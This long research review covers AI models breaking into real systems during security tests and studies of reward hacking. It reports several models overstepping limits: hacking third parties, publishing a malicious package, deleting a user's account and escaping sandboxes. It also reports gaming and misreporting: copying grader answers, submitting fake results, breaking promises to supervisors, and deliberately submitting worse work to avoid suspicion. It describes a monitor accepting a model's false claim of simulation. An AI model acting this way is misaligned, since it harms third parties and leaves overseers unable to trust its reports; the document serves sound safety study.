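In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developers intend. In Anthropic's view, people had set up the test badly and Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. Anthropic also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped, but said three isolated cases couldn't establish a trend.

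On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described an operational failure and two faults in the models. The company's full assessment on September 9 focused mainly on the faults. One was biased reasoning, meaning that Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Another reason for caution was the company's disclosure in August that it had accidentally trained on models' chains of thought in a fraction of its runs. It tries to avoid such training because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic did not name the affected models.

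A fourth incident was known by September. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. In one of them, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems and read one person's private information. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit the exercise. The command for quitting didn't work, and the model tried to give up seven more times.

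Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding them again is some evidence that the method works, although Claude is not an ideal reviewer of its own models' behavior. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors, also built on a Claude model, over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It classed the activity as allowed because of Mythos 5's written claims about a simulation. With those claims removed, it flagged about 50%.

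### Rerunning the incidents

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which Anthropic's researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in an incident, edited what it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, better evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it.

Signs that the target was real mostly didn't stop Mythos 5. In reruns, the researchers added these signs just before the point where the model had committed itself to the malicious package. The share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. A blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of reruns.

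The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. So it could read the evidence correctly but rarely did so while working. It also admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note that the people running the test would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

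Some of this may be the model sliding back into what it was doing rather than lying about its beliefs. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in bounds came immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time when three steps of work came in between. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These sometimes described the environment as real while the model was writing that it was simulated, but the tools can make things up, and Anthropic treats their output as weak evidence.

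Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which it accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read things. A firmer instruction cut the share to zero.

The research model's behaviour had been the good news in July. But when Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Anthropic adds that a small chance of stopping can build up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten steps, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 steps. If the chances were not independent, it might have carried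 on indefinitely.

### Testing newer models in a simulation

Anthropic next built imitation exercises on a simulated internet and tried them on eight models. The exercises could be solved only by going outside the stated bounds. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5, the two newest models. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in only 21% and 22% of runs, so the models did not improve steadily from one generation to the next. Anthropic warns against using the test to rank models precisely.

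In every harmful run, the model had written that the situation was fake in some way, and this time it was. The 82% is therefore hard to interpret, since a model might behave better if it believed that real people were at risk. The newer models' improvement is also hard to interpret, because they could have learned to behave better or just become better at recognising tests of their behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI, after studying AISI's own incident, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about which of these two explanations accounted for the improvement.

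A second set of simulations used ordinary programming jobs that a model could finish only by breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was working in. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its own chart shows that Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried in 70% of runs and Opus 4.6 in 56%. This weakens the assessment's case that Mythos 5 is an outlier. On this measure at least, several generations of Claude had the same tendency, and something in the newer models' training reduced it.

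### The search for a cause in training

If reinforcement learning (RL) had rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common during training. Anthropic checked the training records of five models and found no increase. In Mythos 5's training, an AI classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of attempts early in RL and 2.0% late. The rates for the other four models were also flat or falling. Attempts with biased reasoning therefore seem to have earned no more reward than attempts without it. Anthropic could not find a single root cause.

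This counts against a simple version of the reward explanation, though the evidence has gaps. The most common mild form, at 42% of the flagged cases, was a model reasoning that the tests wouldn't check for some violation. That is much less serious than breaking into a company, and Anthropic isn't sure how closely the mild and severe forms are related. The mix of training tasks also changed, which makes the rates harder to compare.

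The finding covers biased reasoning but not recklessness. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main driver of attempts to escape sandboxes, partly because a version of Claude it had deliberately trained to cheat attacked a simulated Hugging Face, while none of its production models did. In April, three months before the disclosures, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could vet them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It says human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed environments, so those environments stayed in use longer.

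One small group of training tasks does resemble the Mythos 5 incident. The model was working on simulated websites where the intended solution was unavailable, and it resorted to tactics such as guessing passwords and making up data, while writing that this was fine because nothing was real. This happened in about 0.025% of its training attempts and became rarer over time. Anthropic thinks a model trained mostly in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. If so, any company that trains its models this way could produce the same assumption without directly rewarding it.

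The clearest evidence about rewards comes from a few training environments with impossible tasks, in which a model earned a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. It released the version without them, which staff found much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic now thinks that removing them was a mistake.

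In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through RL and trained it on a wider set of such environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the midway copy averaged about 5.2 before this training and about 2.8 after it. The released Mythos 5, which was trained from the same copy, averaged about 4.1. The choice of rewards therefore affected how much of the behaviour remained, even if rewards had not created it.

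Customers who dislike a model that gives up could also push rival companies towards the same fault, even if the companies never share a task or a grader. OpenAI wants persistent models, and Anthropic picked the version of Mythos 5 that it expected its users to prefer.

### Comparing the two companies' cases

In July Anthropic called its incidents "quite different" from OpenAI's, and much of the contrast has held up.

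| | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The models broke out of a closed environment | Open by mistake |
| Agents | About 700 joined the attack and worked together | Seven runs, each with one agent working alone |
| What the agents wrote | Many noted that the attack was out of scope | Mostly that the target was simulated or part of the exercise |
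| Tampering with evidence | Some falsified outputs to fool the scorer | None found |
| Company's finding on RL | Elaborate cheating increased in one training run | Biased reasoning did not increase |

OpenAI's case is much stronger evidence of hacking ability, because its models got past a barrier by using a previously unknown weakness, while Claude went through an open connection and used basic methods on poorly protected systems. It is less clear whose models behaved worse. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that they were breaking the rules, which a monitor could at least detect, while Mythos 5 wrote excuses that a monitor accepted.

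Anthropic also stressed that it had found its incidents through a proactive review. But it started that review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by then the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about six months.

The two findings about RL may not contradict each other, because the companies measured different things. OpenAI tracked elaborate cheating, Anthropic tracked a style of reasoning, and each used its own tools and tasks. An outsider with access to both companies' training records could run the same classifiers on them to find out whether the models really developed differently.

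### Shared tests and shared faults

An OpenAI model also broke into a real site during one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that Irregular had told it of the incident six days earlier. The circumstances were nearly the same as with Opus 4.7. OpenAI's models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open, and the fictional target shared its name with the real site. Neither company has named its victim, so outsiders can't tell whether both models attacked the same one. Irregular told OpenAI that there had been related incidents with other labs in the same test environment.

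The resemblance is only weak evidence about how the companies train their models. If an exercise tells a model to attack a named company, and a real company with that name is within reach, most capable models would probably attack the real one. Suppose, as a guess, that two models would both do this with probability 0.8 if their training had made them similarly reckless, and with probability 0.6 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.3. Irregular built the environment for all four of Anthropic's incidents, so even those are not four independent samples of how Claude behaves.

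Both companies had also switched off their safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The lack of safeguards explains why the attacks weren't blocked, but not why the models attempted them.

Being stuck on a task is a more likely cause. The research model started looking elsewhere when its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the early Opus 4.6 had no working way to quit. At OpenAI, the agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved. Anthropic tested this explanation by telling the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. In reruns that began shortly after the model lost its target, it quit within four steps every time. This is good evidence that being stuck helped cause the incident, and it suggests a simple remedy. Anthropic now asks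 outside testers to confirm that an exercise has a solution before they run it.

AISI's tests allow a fairer comparison because models from different companies faced the same challenges. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 out-of-bounds actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

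In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and then tried to influence its approval. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI on "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". Willison (2026), citing AISI's technical paper, notes that the attempts failed and that AISI knew of no real-world harm.

AISI admitted that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed several systems as off limits but did not explain what the agents could and couldn't do on the open internet.

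Five of the seven models stayed in bounds, so the conditions alone did not make every model overstep, although weaker models may never have got far enough to have the chance. The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is harder to interpret. Mythos 5 had nine of the 10 bad runs and Sol had one. Sol had about 13 runs in total if the 79 runs that did not use Mythos 5 were split evenly among the other six models. In 13 runs, a model exactly as prone to overstepping as Mythos 5 would have at most one bad run about 21% of the time. The two models' actions were also not fully independent, because Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed.

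METR (2026) found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in an initial scan of its own evaluations. But The Decoder reports that Google and Meta also contributed models to the METR study that produced the 44 earlier cases of agents defying their users, so this general kind of misbehaviour may well extend beyond OpenAI and Anthropic.

There is much less public evidence about shared suppliers of training environments. Barber and Denain found that some firms sell the same environments to several customers, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said who made its flawed ones. Anthropic describes producing environments itself and asking their owners to fix them, which suggests that it makes many in-house. Nobody has published a case of the same faulty environment being used at two labs. Supplier lists from both companies would be a first step towards finding one.

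### Outside checks and first accounts

Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR by September 9. The agreement gave METR an initial eight weeks, wide access to transcripts, and interviews with staff who could share confidential information. That period should have ended in early November unless the two sides extended it. As of November 23, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents, although the list is incomplete and omits METR's Hugging Face investigation. Without such a report, most of what outsiders know about the four incidents still comes from Anthropic.

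METR's other recent work on Anthropic suggests what such a report might leave out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. METR's evaluators saw far more for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

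The September assessment can at least be compared with the July disclosure, and the main changes all made Anthropic look worse. The assessment raised the number of incidents from three to four, reclassified a reasonable mistake as biased reasoning, and reported that the model that had stopped did so only rarely. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had reached a database, and in September it added that the model had deleted a user's account. Two small corrections to the September text were in Anthropic's favour. The malicious package had been up for less than an hour instead of 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system instead of several. OpenAI's first post also made the company look better, since it left out the warnings from May and June.

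Anthropic need not have been dishonest. It published a week after it started looking, and the quickest evidence to read was the models' own reasoning, which happened to make both the models and Anthropic look less at fault. A reader can still allow for the slant. Suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that the incidents were mainly operational failures. If Anthropic would say so at first with 90% probability when it is true and 60% probability when its models are badly at fault, the July account raises the chance only to 60%. If Anthropic would later blame its models with 60% probability when they are at fault and 10% probability when they are not, the September account then lowers the chance to 20%.

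The September account is more credible because it hurts Anthropic. But by then the company had an extra reason to be frank, because METR was due to read the same transcripts and could have contradicted its account.

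## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning teaches models to chase reward

OpenAI and Anthropic each studied their models' misbehaviour with their own tools and tasks, so their accounts of the break-ins can't show whether the two companies' models cheat alike. In 2026, several outside researchers gave the same tasks to models from different companies. Others studied the harder question of what causes the cheating by comparing saved copies of a model from different points in its training.

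### How often different companies' models cheat

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on multi-step computing jobs, such as cleaning data or using a log to find the cause of a fault. Every job could be solved honestly. Thaman arranged the files as public benchmarks often do, with some of the grader's material within the model's reach, but planted no traps.

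One task was to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, looked around the folder, found a grader's file that listed the answers, and copied them in two steps. Another task was to build and test a small predictive model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, worked out that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures.

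Such cheating ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. Within each company, Thaman compared a model whose training relied heavily on reinforcement learning (RL) with one whose later training combined RL with other methods.

| Company | Broader mix of training | Cheating rate | Leans more on RL | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9% | o3 | 11.8% |
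| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% |

Ability alone doesn't explain the differences in cheating. Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of the jobs (88.5% and 87.9%), but only o3 cheated.

The DeepSeek pair is the most informative because the two models share an architecture and pretraining, so whatever made them different happened afterwards. The gap between their cheating rates is also too large to be luck. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1 to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5% for R1-Zero, and R1-Zero cheated more on all four types of job.

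But the two models differ in more than RL. DeepSeek applied RL to R1-Zero straight after pretraining, whereas V3 went through supervised fine-tuning. So R1-Zero may cheat more because of RL, or because it wasn't trained on the examples of good behavior that made V3 less likely to cheat. A controlled experiment would test one fine-tuned model before and after RL, changing nothing else. Thaman accepts that the comparison is observational.

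The other three pairs show the same pattern. If RL made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, all four would come out this way one time in 16. However, Anthropic also used RL on Sonnet 4.5, the newer model in its pair. In order of release, Anthropic's Sonnet models went from 0.6% to 3.9% and then to zero, which could just as well mean the company noticed a problem and trained it away.

The small rates are less trustworthy than the large gaps. Thaman describes ten instances of each type of job, with six steps in each, so a single exploit should give that type a rate of 1.7%. Yet V3's published rate for one type is 0.4%, so the figures can't come from simply counting exploits in that sample.

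A model with a cheating rate of zero may still cheat under other conditions. When Thaman made the honest route harder and left the shortcuts as they were, all 13 models cheated more often. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, o3's to 19.6%, and the rates of the two Claude models that had never cheated to 1.8% and 1.2%. When models had to do a chain of jobs, cheating jumped at the fifth job, the first where the model couldn't check its own work. Moving the grader's files out of reach and tightening the checks cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no effect on how many jobs the models completed.

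Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, deliberately planted shortcuts so that software could record when a model used one. They ran 12 models through text games such as Wordle, Minesweeper and Battleship, and gave the models files to browse. In the one-player games, a hidden file held the solution, and some games also had a bug that made winning easy. In the two-player games, a model could find its opponent's instructions and read them or add to them.

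The average rate across the four shortcuts ranged from 8.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, but the pattern across individual shortcuts differed greatly between models.

| Model | Read the solution | Exploited a bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edited opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
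| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |

GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 come from three rival companies and have nearly the same profile, which is about the closest to convergence that these tests show. But two models from one company can differ about as much as models from different companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which like Gemma 4 comes from Google, was the least likely of the 12 models to exploit a bug and by far the most likely to tamper with its opponent. OpenAI's GPT-5-codex cheated nearly three times as often as its GPT-5.4.

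The three models behave alike on the shortcut that is hardest to interpret. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weak player may trigger a bug by accident and a model may open a file out of curiosity. The instructions in the main test didn't forbid looking around. In side experiments with five of the models, an explicit ban on cheating reduced it but didn't stop it, and harder puzzles generally led to more of it. Three of those models also played ten games of Wordle in a row, keeping their memory between games. Once a model had read the hidden answer in one game, it almost always did so again, which doesn't look like an accident.

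In a third study, *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 hard repair jobs from three large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui tested eight models from five Chinese companies, using Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, with three attempts at each job. To remove the answers, Gui blocked internet access and erased every later version of the code from each project's history.

Nearly every model still went looking for the finished repair. A model typically tried the job honestly and got stuck, then searched the project's history, then the raw storage underneath it, and finally the rest of the disk. Models from different companies used similar sequences of commands. They did so mostly on the hardest jobs, as in the other two studies.

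Gui argues that the models learned this from leaky training environments, in which searching the project's history did turn up the answer. The environment builders whom Barber and Denain interviewed had described the same leak. This explanation is plausible, and it would explain why the models search even where there is nothing to find. But Gui looked only at finished models. Human programmers also check whether somebody has already fixed a bug, so the habit could come from pretraining, and distillation could have spread it from one company to the next. An honest engineer might also do some of what Gui puts in the most serious tier, such as listing the software installed on the machine.

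The models share the same few tricks, and hard tasks lead almost all of them to use these tricks, but the rates vary far too much to call this one common behaviour. The RL formula roughly predicts this pattern if companies reward similar things but train from different starting points and to different degrees.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* gives a more direct reason to suspect RL. It studied models trained on verifiable rewards, using puzzles that required them to find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The models instead listed the right label for each train. The automatic checker accepted the list, although the models had found no rule.

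Reward hacking does not require a model to think about rewards. Meinke (2026), of Apollo Research, gives the example in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* of a well-known boat-racing program that spun in circles collecting points and had no concept of a reward. Reward-seeking, by contrast, depends on what the model believes about its grader. Meinke describes a model that could rig some tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem properly. That model is reward-seeking even though it has not cheated, and the concern is that it may cheat when it thinks nobody is checking.

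Reward-seeking is hard to measure from behaviour, because a model that follows the developer's intentions and one that optimises only for the grader act identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes too.

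They begin with a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training, and duplicate it. They then train each duplicate on invented documents written like research papers, news articles and textbooks. The first set of documents describes a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python, and company leaders who insist on ordinary for-loops. The second set swaps the two preferences. Finally, both duplicates do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each one writes a list comprehension. The measure is a subtraction:

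grader gap = rate when the grader likes comprehensions − rate when the grader dislikes them

If the first duplicate uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its leaders over the grader would have a negative gap, and a model influenced by neither would have a gap close to zero.

The documents set the company leaders' preferences against the grader's, which removes most of the ambiguity about why a model switches to comprehensions. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might switch because it assumed that users liked comprehensions too, or just because it had read so much about them.

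Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been much easier for the researchers, but a capable model may not believe the statement or may recognise it as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users were supposed to prefer.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from a training run of o3 that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They used three harmless points of programming style and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew as RL went on. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the gap stayed fairly flat. The trend varied in strength across task sets, and Højmark and colleagues claim it only for some of them.

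They then tested whether a model keeps its promises, which matters more than programming style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The figures below are the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

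| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so they did not cause the 87% rate. Documents in which the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, and nearly stopped the promise-breaking. This also counts against the idea that o3 had simply become determined to finish its tasks by any means, because such a model would have kept breaking promises whatever the grader rewarded. A second test, in which a model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

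The experiment doesn't fully rule out another explanation. Late checkpoints may absorb documents better than early ones, so that the same mild preference for the grader has a larger effect. The flat results for other authorities are only weak evidence against this, because a model with no preference between users and company leaders will show no gap between them, however thoroughly it has learned what each wants. Testing directly how firmly each checkpoint held its new beliefs would help separate the two explanations.

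A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports tests of the method on models whose leanings the researchers already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to flatter a different authority: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On a set of short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to cheat. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A cheating version of Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, moved much less, and Redwood had already judged its cheating habit to be weaker.

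The o3 checkpoints were never released to the public in that form, so their results are weak evidence about the o3 that people used. The 33 points are interesting because they come from the ordinary gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, and it too tended to follow the grader's preference on this point of style.

Training a model to cheat can thus make it more attentive to graders in general. Anthropic also deliberately trained a model to cheat, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face, which none of the company's production models did. This suggests that the effects can spread beyond attention to graders. Because both experiments used heavy, deliberate training in cheating, they don't show how much cheating a model learns in an ordinary training run, or whether that smaller amount is enough to cause these effects.

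The o3 result is more credible than a typical company claim because it is awkward for OpenAI and most of the researchers work at Apollo. The companion post is dated July 21, the day OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so nobody can have designed the experiment as a reply to the public argument that followed. However, only OpenAI has the o3 checkpoints, so no outsider can repeat the central experiment.

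### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

Outsiders can repeat the experiment on other models, though. Olmo 3 is well suited to this because the Allen Institute published checkpoints from before and after RL. A participant in ARENA, a training course in AI safety, tried the method on Olmo 3 and reported that the effect did not appear. The results are in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), posted on the LessWrong forum on December 4. (RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards.) The post includes the code, the documents and every test output, so others can look for mistakes.

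Olmo 3's RL may have been too narrow. It covered only maths, code, instruction following and general chat. OpenAI hasn't published a list for o3, but a leading company probably uses a much wider range of tasks. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, uses a toy mathematical model to argue that variety matters. When there are only a few kinds of task, a model can do well by learning a specific habit for each. With more kinds of task, the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards becomes relatively more useful. In the toy model, more varied training can make reward-seeking win out even if it was very rare at the start. This fits the difference between o3 and Olmo, but so would many other explanations, and nobody has yet tested it by varying the range of tasks in a real model.

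Olmo's training may also have taught it too little about graders. The method works only if the model connects an invented document about "the grader" with its own situation. Otherwise it will show no gap, even if RL has shaped it thoroughly. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* provides some evidence on this by measuring how often the model's outputs included a remark that it was probably being tested. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. It rose substantially in supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply in the next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers, and rose again in RL. It was also roughly twice as high in Olmo 3.1 as in Olmo 3. Both have 32 billion parameters, and Olmo 3.1 differs only in having about three more weeks of RL.

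RL did make Olmo talk more about tests, so the failed replication can't mean that RL had no effect on how Olmo responds to them. But a model can recognize a test without trying to score well on it, and Olmo is an example if both findings hold up.

The training stages before RL could also matter. Olmo first went through preference training, which had just reduced its talk of tests. The original effect might also be smaller or less consistent than the headline figures suggest, since it varied across tasks even in o3.

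The failure should noticeably weaken a reader's belief that RL on verifiable rewards generally makes models reward-seeking, but a course project on one open model could easily miss a real effect. Suppose such a project would find nothing 40% of the time if the general claim is true and 90% of the time if it is false. A reader who was 70% confident in the claim should then drop to about 51%. The result is almost no evidence against the narrower claim about o3. It mainly shows that RL with automatic checks isn't enough on its own to make a model reward-seeking, at least in the amount and form that Olmo received.

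### Measuring what training selects for

The experiments so far compare a model before and after training, but two projects from late 2026 try to measure what happens at each step. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal method for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. A trait can be any feature of a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked the method across different RL pipelines. It aims to replace arguments about why a trait ought to spread with numbers that people can compare.

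*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, from November, takes a similar approach and borrows its mathematics from evolutionary biology. The Price equation splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

change in average = Cov(w, z) + E[w · Δz]

Here z is the trait's score on one of the model's attempts at a task. The factor w is how much more or less likely a training step makes that attempt, scaled to average 1. Δz is how much the attempt's score changes because the model has changed, and E is the average over attempts before the step.

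The equation follows from a line of algebra. After the step, the average trait is E[w(z + Δz)]. Subtracting the old average, E[z], leaves the two terms.

The first term, selection, is the covariance between the trait and the training factor. It is positive when training tends to favour attempts with the trait. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself. For instance, if the trait is a pattern of activity inside the network, the same text may produce more of it after the network has changed.

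In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts, and an internal pattern associated with thinking about the grader is active in 20 of them. Of those 20 attempts, 12 pass, as do 32 of the other 80. A training step then makes every passing attempt one and a half times as likely relative to a failing one. This selection raises the share of attempts with the pattern from 20% to 21.3%, a gain of 1.3 points. If the pattern also becomes active in three passing attempts where it used to be absent, transmission adds another 3.7 points, bringing the share to 25%.

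If attempts with and without the pattern had passed equally often, selection would not have raised the pattern's share. Repeating the same selection step on the same attempts could not raise that share above 27%, because only 12 of the 44 passing attempts have the pattern. Once every attempt passes, all of them earn the same reward and selection has no further effect. For a minority habit to become nearly universal, a model needs either tasks where the habit largely determines whether an attempt passes, or transmission.

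Selecting attempts by their reward can reinforce behaviour that accompanies high reward without causing it. Attempts that consider the grader may also be longer and more careful, and the care may be what earns the reward. If so, training would still make considering the grader more common. A company that wanted to remove this behaviour would have to find out whether it or the care was earning the reward.

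*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the equation on three internal patterns in a model learning school maths. At the start, one pattern tended to accompany correct answers, one tended to accompany wrong answers, and one was neutral. To isolate selection, the researchers froze each attempt's trait score so that transmission was zero, then trained the model for 20 steps. The direction in which each pattern moved matched its initial link to reward. The size and course of the change differed between patterns, and the patterns levelled off early while the model's maths kept improving. The researchers conclude that the equation accurately accounts for the changes.

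The Price equation is an identity, so it must hold if one measures every term correctly, which makes the result less surprising. The useful finding is that one can measure the terms in a real training run, and that the link to reward at the start gives some idea of what will happen later. It is much harder to know whether that still works for reward-seeking over thousands of steps and with a changing mix of tasks.

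The equation also helps interpret Anthropic's finding that biased reasoning did not increase in its models during RL. A flat total can mean that the reward had no effect on biased reasoning, or that it reinforced biased reasoning while something else in training reduced it by the same amount. A company with the training records could tell which happened, and therefore whether repairing the graders is worth the effort.

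Selection can only work on variety that already exists. In the 2025 *Echo Chamber* experiment by Zhao and colleagues, RL made one answer format from pretraining dominant, and a common format could win out over a more accurate one. If the same holds for cheating, the shortcut that takes over would depend on the mix of habits a model brings to RL as well as on what the graders reward.

The o3 measurements are consistent with that picture but don't confirm it. The early checkpoint already leaned towards its grader by 16 points in the promise test, so RL may have strengthened an existing tendency in the late one. But the early checkpoint had already been through some RL. Testing whether the tendency began in pretraining would require a checkpoint from before RL, which the Olmo replication could use. Reward-seeking also differs in kind from a format, which is a fixed style that a model can repeat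 without understanding why it is rewarded. Because reward-seeking adapts to whatever the model believes its grader wants, it can produce behaviour that no reward singled out.

### Whether the finding extends to other companies

Meinke, one of the researchers behind the o3 experiment, thinks the matter is largely settled. On December 6 he wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, and cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of the danger. Presumably no training task had rewarded breaking into Hugging Face. In his view, the models came to attack it by working out what would score well.

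The attack supports him in one respect. The agents that tried to fool a check missing from OpenAI's version of the test were acting on a false belief about their grader, the kind of situation the contrastive method creates on purpose. Their behavior is harder to explain as a habit that the grader had directly rewarded. Still, this evidence comes from one company's models in one extraordinary test.

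There is less evidence that RL teaches models from different companies to chase reward. The contrastive method has been used to compare only one company's model, o3, before and after ordinary RL, and an attempt to replicate the result on another model failed. For Anthropic, Højmark and colleagues rely on the company's system cards. An internal monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of the RL episodes that Anthropic sampled. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this could affect its behaviour. The card for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

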